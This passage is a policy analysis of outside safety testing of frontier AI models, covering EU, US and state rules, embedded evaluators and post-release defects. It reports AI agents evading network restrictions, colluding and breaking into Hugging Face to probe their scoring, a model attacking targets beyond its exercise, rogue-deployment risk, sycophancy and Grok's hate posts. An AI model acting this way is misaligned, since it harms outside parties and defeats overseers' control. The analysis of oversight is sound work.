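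In February 2026, Anthropic changed its rules so that it would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). An earlier version of the rules had already allowed lighter testing for smaller updates. It required a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than its predecessors, which meant having four times the effective computing power or six months' worth of accumulated improvements. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 did not meet this standard and relied on automated tests.

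These rules concern safeguards, pauses and the developer's own assessments, and none of them directly shortens the time outside testers get. They are therefore better evidence of competitive pressure than of its effect on outside testing.

Testers have their own reasons to accept a short window. A group that turns down three days with a model may not see it at all before release, and risks losing the next invitation. Apollo accepted a short window with Opus 4.6 but refused to present the result as an assessment.

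### Pauses and a shelved release in 2026

AI companies sometimes pause work despite commercial pressure. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused more work in September because an agent had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The second pause also covered tool-use evaluations of the most capable models, so it may have interrupted safety testing.

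OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Giving up a planned release has a commercial cost, so it is stronger evidence of restraint than a promise in a safety framework.

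In these accounts, however, outside testing before release did not trigger any of the three decisions. The two pauses followed incidents during OpenAI's own testing and training, and its own tests exposed the problem with GPT-6.1. UK AISI had already seen GPT-6 Astra fail in a similar way, by attacking targets outside its exercise, and this finding may have led OpenAI to look more carefully for such failures in the next model. There is no public evidence that it did, and OpenAI released Astra despite the finding.

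OpenAI has said that outside assessments help shape its decisions about releasing models. Before the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, for instance, experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice. Their scores became part of the overall assessment. But OpenAI's examples don't include a release that it delayed because of an outside test. Apollo got no more than three days with Astra, despite the August pause.

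## Laws, agreements and standards that set testing time and access

A developer that gives testers an extra month may fall behind its rivals. A rule that applied to all developers would remove much of that disadvantage. Since 2025, governments and testers have written rules, agreements and standards on outside testing, but few set a length of time for it.

### The EU code of practice

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published on 10 July 2025. It is meant for developers whose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

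Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory has to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
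- loss of human control over the model
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Testers have to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. The testers also have to attack the safeguards, and do so more thoroughly the more the developer relies on them to justify the release.

Testers must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. For example, the Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a minimum requirement, but a signatory could argue that its own case is an exception. It is also unclear when the 20 days begin. Testers can do some of the design work before they have the model, so a developer might count days when testers had no access to it.

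Under the rules on access, testers may need, depending on the risk, the chain of thought, a helpful-only version, data on the model's internal activity, relevant training data and earlier test results. The signatory also has to provide enough computing power for long runs and repeats, which an endpoint with tight usage limits would not allow. It may not store or analyse outside testers' inputs or the model's answers without the testers' permission. Otherwise, it could learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

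A signatory doesn't need outside testers if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code was published. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability or of the risk in question, except for small increases that don't make it materially more dangerous. Few flagship models would qualify, but cheaper versions might. GPT-5.6 Terra would be a borderline case, because it scored higher than the flagship Sol on one biology test.

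The code also lets a signatory go ahead without outside testers if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. To qualify, testers need relevant expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. The European Commission was still working out more detailed requirements almost a year after it published the code. In June 2026, its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside testers should be.

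Even when outsiders test the model, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer also has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. It has to attach any available reports from outside testers and explain why it chose those testers, or justify having none.

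If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and then the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report doesn't have to include the outside testers' findings, so the office might not see them until three weeks after release.

### AEF-1 and the meaning of "appropriate" access

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has also written a standard, AEF-1. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the network planned to release a new standard for independent evaluations at its public launch in San Diego.

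Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1 as a set of minimum operating conditions. Testers should have enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are testing. Where relevant, they should also see the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about the model's training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune the model, testers should be able to as well.

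AEF-1 has no legal force, so a developer that does not follow its terms faces no penalty unless it has agreed to them in a contract. A shared standard can still save time, because developers and testers have less to negotiate before testing starts. It could also make it harder for a developer to turn down one testing group's conditions and find another group that asks for less.

The EU code has a different weakness, which is that its standard is vague. Much of what it requires has to be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A signatory can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each of these three options to make "appropriate" more concrete.

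| Level | Term in the code | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Queries, checkpoints, chain of thought, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | State of the art | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter responses | AL1 plus detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
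| AL3 | More innovative | AL2 plus full access to the model's internal activity and filters, and more flexible fine-tuning | AL2 plus a breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test result |

They think that developers could offer AL2 today with little security risk. No outside tester had yet tried AL3's deepest access on a closed model, although researchers had found it useful on open ones. These levels are one group's interpretation of the code, and the group warns that following best practice or even the state of the art isn't necessarily enough to comply.

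The time requirements are the hardest to reconcile with current practice. Even AL1, the lowest level, requires more time than most named testers have had, although it is supposed to reflect best practice.

More access to a model can partly make up for a short test. For example, testers who can see word probabilities can get a more precise result from fewer runs. But testers with only three days have little use for hundreds of pages of internal documents. Some faults, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers), are very hard to find without looking inside the model, however long the test lasts.

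### American agreements and Executive Order 14409

The United States has relied on voluntary arrangements. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers, but it can't compel any of them to hand over a model. It had one week each to test Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, about a quarter of the time the EU code gives as an example.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Its section on testing covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also works on cyber defence, uses a classified threshold to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is only consulted.

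The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get early access so they can protect critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

The 30 days are a maximum, not a minimum like the EU's 20 business days, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the order's wording. The window also ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the developer left the government's access open, agencies could keep testing during the partner stage and report problems before general release.

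An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day window for government access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness. The final order shortened the window to 30 days. Competition therefore probably influenced the government's timetable as well as the developers'.

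Under the order, a developer can refuse to take part without penalty, and the government gains no authority to require licences or permits. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, argues in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a substantial process for government review before release. The firm also calls this the administration's first direct involvement in pre-release testing, which overlooks CAISI's earlier work on Opus 4.5. But the firm is right that refusing may still have consequences. Earlier in 2026, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, and a developer might worry about similar treatment.

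The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set the threshold and design the voluntary framework. The threshold is classified, so outsiders can't tell from the order alone which releases it applies to. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the continued lack of a public definition of a covered model and public criteria for trusted partners.

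The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure premises and technical staff. The government would still make the final decision. The extra assessment would have to fit into the same 30 days unless the government asked for a longer window.

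### Which government tests first

The executive order contains no rule about testing by foreign governments, so the White House's reported request in September that UK AISI wait for American tests went beyond it. If those tests took the full 30 days, UK AISI would have to wait a month to start its own. A developer ready to release by then would have to delay the launch or release the model without British results.

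The United States may have a good reason to test first. A model that finds flaws in software could expose weaknesses in American government systems, and officials may want to repair them before anyone else can use the model. This is a better reason to delay the release than to delay an ally's tests, provided the ally can keep the model and its findings secure.

The two governments' tests can also produce different findings. The benchmark of cyber capability that the order calls for might show that a model could attack targets outside its exercise, but not whether it would do so unasked, as GPT-6 Astra did in UK AISI's simulation. If both governments tested at the same time, a developer could use both sets of findings without waiting longer.

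The White House's policy lasted only a few weeks, but neither the order nor the EU code would prevent a similar request in future.

### Audits at fixed intervals

Most of the new American laws and bills deal with audits or auditors. An audit reviews a company at regular intervals, while pre-release testing examines one model when its developer can still change it. Kalkar and colleagues list the main measures as of October 2026. Several of these measures use the term "independent verification organisation" for an outside body that a government has approved to assess AI.

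| Law or bill | Status | What it requires or offers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have independent audits concerning catastrophic risks | Every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, September 2026 | Verification organisations must get state approval; developers don't have to use them | Approval by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state | By 2029 |
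| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five approved verification organisations | No interval given |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers would need assessments by licensed organisations | Every six months |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Organisations licensed by CAISI would audit frontier models | Every six months |

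Of the enacted laws in the table, only Illinois's requires frontier developers to have an outside review. Leading developers release a model about every two months, so as many as six releases could fall between annual audits, or about three if audits took place every six months. An audit can still reveal problems that a test of one model would miss, such as a company routinely giving testers only three days.

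Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the reviewer assessed, and that a new version needs a new review. If lawmakers accepted this, a favourable audit in January would not cover a new version released in March. The reviewer would have to assess each important release, or at least check what had changed.

Connecticut makes verification voluntary and lets a company whose system passes use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This incentive might persuade some companies to take part, but it doesn't tie the review to a release date.

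Requiring an audit also achieves little if the company can withhold the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would require testers to state in advance what access they need, for how long and why. A company could object and suggest an alternative, and an impartial arbitrator would make a binding decision. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which has comparable rules for researchers who want data from large online platforms. The arbitrator would have to decide within days, because a long dispute shortly before release would help a company withholding access.

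New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It mainly covers developers' own safety plans and incident reports. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

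None of the measures described here requires a favourable result from an independent tester before release. The EU code comes closest, because a signatory usually has to arrange an outside evaluation before release and consider the results. But the signatory can still release the model over a tester's objections if it judges the risk acceptable. American defence law is stricter about timing, since a major weapon can't normally go into full production until operational testing is complete.

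Anthropic has suggested a bill that would link government action to test results. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would step in only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. The potential harm would have to reach at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Many serious defects would fall below that threshold, and the government, not the tester, would still decide whether to act.

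### Should testers have a fixed minimum window?

The best argument for a fixed minimum testing time is that it would help developers who want to be careful. If every leading developer had to wait, none would gain an advantage by cutting testing short. This works only if the rule covers all serious competitors, and neither the EU code nor any American state law covers them all on its own.

Testers would also be able to plan. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities. In the earlier worked example, extending a three-day window to 28 days gave testers 26 times as many useful runs for each risk. More time can also benefit developers, because a hurried test can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

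The public might accept some delay. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll doesn't show that people would want four weeks for every release, or how they would feel about losing access to a useful product in the meantime.

A four-week delay is about half the time between releases at a leading developer. It would also hold back a model that security teams may need to find and repair flaws before attackers do. Developers could begin outside testing while they are still improving the model, but they would have to stop changing it for four weeks to give testers 20 business days with the final version.

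There may also be too few testers. Suppose ten developers each released six models a year, and each release needed four weeks of outside testing for each of the EU's four risks. One team would need 960 weeks to do that work, so it would take 20 teams working 48 weeks a year. With six people per team, that would be 120 specialists, almost five times METR's technical staff. Exempting minor updates would reduce the number, but a minimum testing window would still require money, perhaps from a pooled fund.

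Leaks are a weaker objection to longer testing windows, because the risk depends more on what testers can see than on how many days they have. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that testers who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. A helpful-only model would also be useful to a criminal who obtained it. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving each tester only the access the work requires and closing accounts automatically when the work ends. METR's loss of a key for public models shows that testers also need good security, which a shorter window would not have provided.

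A fixed number can also become outdated. The EU's computing threshold covered only a handful of models when lawmakers chose it, but the code's chairs warn in the European Commission's chapter that it could cover hundreds within a few years. Similarly, better automation might make a four-week time limit longer than routine tests need, while longer and harder tasks might make it too short. The chairs recommend reviewing the rules regularly, such as every two years, but a leading developer could release about 12 models in that time.

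The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers a flexible approach in which developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This makes sense for a minor update, or when an outsider only has to check how the developer ran its own tests. But it leaves the choice to the developer, which loses most from a delay and may sincerely believe that a short test is enough.

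A default minimum testing period with exceptions would probably work better than a rigid rule or complete freedom. The EU code already takes roughly this approach, but its 20 business days would be more useful if they began when evaluators had working access to a near-final model and ended before the release decision. A developer that wanted a shorter period could give the regulator its reasons before release, while the regulator could still object. Even four weeks at the end of development may be too short for a model with a large jump in capability, which is one reason to let evaluators start work inside the company while the model is still in training.

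## Testing during development instead of just before release

A minimum testing window before release is still based on the idea that a model becomes dangerous when it is released. METR argued against this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys come before the sale because the main danger is to the buyer. But a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, possibly before anyone outside the company knows it exists. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone uses them.

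### How a model can do harm before release

Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use the model for their own purposes. Employees could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company, and it could start doing so during training.

A developer can end the risks from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or stopping its own staff from using it, but stopping the training doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. An outside tester who first sees a model two weeks before release is therefore much too late to say whether the developer needed better security during training.

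METR wanted developers to forecast what their next models would be able to do, and to avoid building any they could not handle safely. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before their staff used a model widely. By that standard, the outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished late, because OpenAI had already deployed the model broadly inside the company.

Earlier tests would not prevent theft either, though a developer could use them to judge how well it needs to guard a model. METR therefore argues both for testing earlier and for putting more effort into security, monitoring and whistleblower protection.

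### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

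METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them.

The incident is strong evidence for one part of METR's 2025 argument. Another company was harmed although no customer, thief or malicious employee was involved, and a test scheduled for the weeks before release could not have prevented it. The incident provides little evidence about the risks of theft or misuse by staff.

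Earlier testing can increase the danger if the test environment is not secure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced three real breaches to misconfigured evaluations. Outsiders therefore have good reason to examine the test environment as well as the model.

The incident also shows how hard it is to judge a developer's monitoring from outside. In its 26 June summary of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use as a reassuring sign, because the monitoring had found several incidents and OpenAI had shared them. But METR had no way of counting the incidents that the monitoring missed. The attack on Hugging Face began 15 days after the summary, and Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI had traced it.

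### What still depends on release

METR still considered testing before release important for stopping criminals from using a model for cyberattacks and for preventing the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. These risks grow with the number of users. A failure that happens once in a million conversations may never occur among a developer's staff but could occur every day after public release.

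Release also changes who is trying to get past the safeguards. Staff may have access to a version without them, while a malicious customer has to get past the refusals and filters in the finished product. Somebody therefore has to test the final configuration, even if testers have already worked with the model for months. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't fix it after release.

Some risks become clear only once a model is in use. Kalkar and colleagues note that the same model could draft emails or screen job applicants, and that perhaps only the second use needs an independent evaluation. They want checks to continue after release, drawing on incident reports and evidence from real use. An evaluator inside the developer would have trouble assessing how thousands of other companies use its model.

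### Assessing a whole company

METR has tried assessing companies on its own schedule instead of waiting for a release. Its *Frontier Risk Report* covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies shared internal models with METR and told it how they monitored their agents and how fast their capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be disclosed, and then wrote the public report.

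METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to detect or shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

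The Hugging Face incident came less than two months after METR published that conclusion. The agents did far more than anyone had authorised, though it wasn't a clear case of rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the evaluation itself. A test of a single model would probably not have assessed how well four companies could detect this kind of behaviour.

Periodic reports also have a timing problem. METR published this one on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended, so some of the models it examined could have been out of date by then. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

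The companies also kept a great deal of control. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the project without the public being told. METR offered this option to get the companies to take part, but it means readers can't know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. METR said the project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Evaluators inside the company

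An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this arrangement and proposes giving evaluators the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who assess similar risks. An evaluator could then follow up a surprising result without first negotiating for more access, and the company could keep its most sensitive material on its own premises.

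The investigation at OpenAI shows why it helps to agree on access in advance. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators who already knew OpenAI's systems might have spent more of those six days on the incident itself.

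On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing program of hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators employee-like access too. Neither promise gave the evaluators the right to stop a release. Anthropic said it would continue to train and release models while the evaluators worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

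#### Accenture

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after Amodei's promise. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic described giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

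Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic (2025) had also announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around Claude, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

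On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for independence. One condition, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, is that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture's arrangement is hard to reconcile with that condition.

#### METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic employees can talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

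METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a system with three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
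| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. Infobae reports that the list also includes sufficient access and the freedom to publish. SecureBio isn't yet free to publish, so its work doesn't meet Anthropic's standard. METR comes closest because it takes no money from AI companies and had planned to use its own. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

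METR's team of six is small for the job. It makes up about a quarter of METR's technical staff and, at IFP's estimate of staff costs, costs about $2.1 million a year. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. That money is for building capacity in general, so the two sums aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the evaluator Anthropic pays could soon have many more people than METR, which it doesn't pay.

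### Who controls publication

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said this was still the case on 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

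Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. Anthropic therefore confirmed part of the story, and the first of its three tiers now contains the same rule. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

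METR's recent work shows how much the terms can vary:

| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Redact or anonymise its own confidential information; no right to approve the public report |
| Summary of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review and approve the text; block conclusions that depended on confidential information |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Redact confidential information |
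| Embedded work at Anthropic, from October | Require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance; no veto |

METR's publication rights varied. A month after publishing a report that no company could veto, it accepted OpenAI's right to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had a legal right to block the rest. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

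Developers have secrets worth protecting and worry that an evaluator could carry them to a rival. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work. That would make it hard to interview staff in private, which METR has asked developers to allow. They also considered barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. This could seriously burden a small organisation like METR, which would need a separate team for each developer.

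Redactions are hardest to judge when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. In November, METR published an analysis of the pace of research at Anthropic, separate from the embedded work. Drawing on internal data and staff interviews, it found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot". He argued that explaining exactly what caused the speedup would help others go faster too.

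That is a plausible reason, and McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Under the October terms, an embedded METR team could say publicly that it thought a redaction was unjustified, as long as it did not reveal the redacted information. Readers would then know that something important might be missing.

Control over when a report is published can matter as much as control over what it says, because a developer with a right of approval can delay the report past a release by answering slowly. METR sent the companies a draft of the *Frontier Risk Report* one week before publication and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It still corrected errors and added information when they commented. A fixed notice period protects secrets reasonably well if both sides have already agreed on which confidential facts can appear.

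### Does better access justify the dependence?

An embedded team could save a lot of time, because it can set up and adapt its tests while the developer is still training the model and can ask the engineers when something looks wrong. The three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI exposed weaknesses in internal monitoring that testing a model through an API could not have revealed. METR published the OpenAI results in October, three months after the Hugging Face incident.

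But the evaluator also has more to lose. METR said in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced which redactions it challenged. It also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the report's emphasis and tone, among other things, in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they made some of their decisions partly because they feared discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders.

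METR stands by its conclusions in both cases, and there is no evidence that it hid a serious danger. Leaving out a weak and irrelevant criticism is ordinary editing, but the evaluator decides what is irrelevant while hoping to keep its access, and readers can't see the claims it dropped.

Kalkar and colleagues think that embedding could lead to capture, in which evaluation serves developers more than the public. Access still depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which choose the evaluators and set the terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is weak here because those examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't replace them with a firm it prefers.

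Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge many of these dangers and try to limit them with rules agreed in advance. The developer should give evaluators any information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. The evaluators should work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive facts, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would also have to publish a plan for acting on the recommendations it accepts.

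A quarterly report could still come too late for a release, so the paper also proposes a way to raise urgent concerns. A senior employee would be responsible for responding, and serious or unresolved problems would go to a body within the company's own governance system, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The paper recommends reporting the worst unresolved cases to a government body as embedded assessments mature, but the Hugging Face incident is a good argument for doing this from the start, because the victim was outside the company.

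Even with these rules, a developer could end a voluntary arrangement after a critical report. A law could guarantee access, and a pooled fund could remove the developer's choice of evaluator. Until those exist, it makes sense to keep testers outside the company as well. An embedded team can more easily examine training, internal use and monitoring. A publicly funded institute such as UK AISI has less to lose from a harsh report and can test the version that customers will get, if the developer gives it enough time.

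## Defects found after release and what it costs to fix them late

However good the testing is, users will find some defects first. The harm depends on how many people use the model before the developer notices the defect and how fast the developer can fix it. The four cases below, from 2025 and 2026, had very different causes, and a longer outside test before release would probably have prevented only one of them.

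### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was overly agreeable, or sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

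OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like to hear that they are right, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

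OpenAI had run automated tests on the update, asked its own experts to talk to the model, and done an A/B test in which a small number of users got the new version. The automated results looked good and the users liked the model. But OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec has an entire section on it.

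Some of OpenAI's experts said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI knew from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when nobody could measure them precisely.

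Running the same tests for longer would only have produced more thumbs-up ratings. An outside tester looking for sycophancy would probably have found it quickly, because people noticed it in ordinary conversation. However, OpenAI says it uses outside red-teamers for frontier models and risky new products, and this was a routine update. OpenAI had also overruled its own experts, so it might have overruled an outsider with the same vague doubts.

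### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code around Grok and accidentally brought back old instructions on how to interpret users' posts. The chatbot began to repeat and amplify extremist content, and some of its own posts praised Adolf Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

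People noticed the fault because Grok's posts were public. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI credited X's millions of users with helping it find problems quickly. It also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, so any earlier filter was probably weak.

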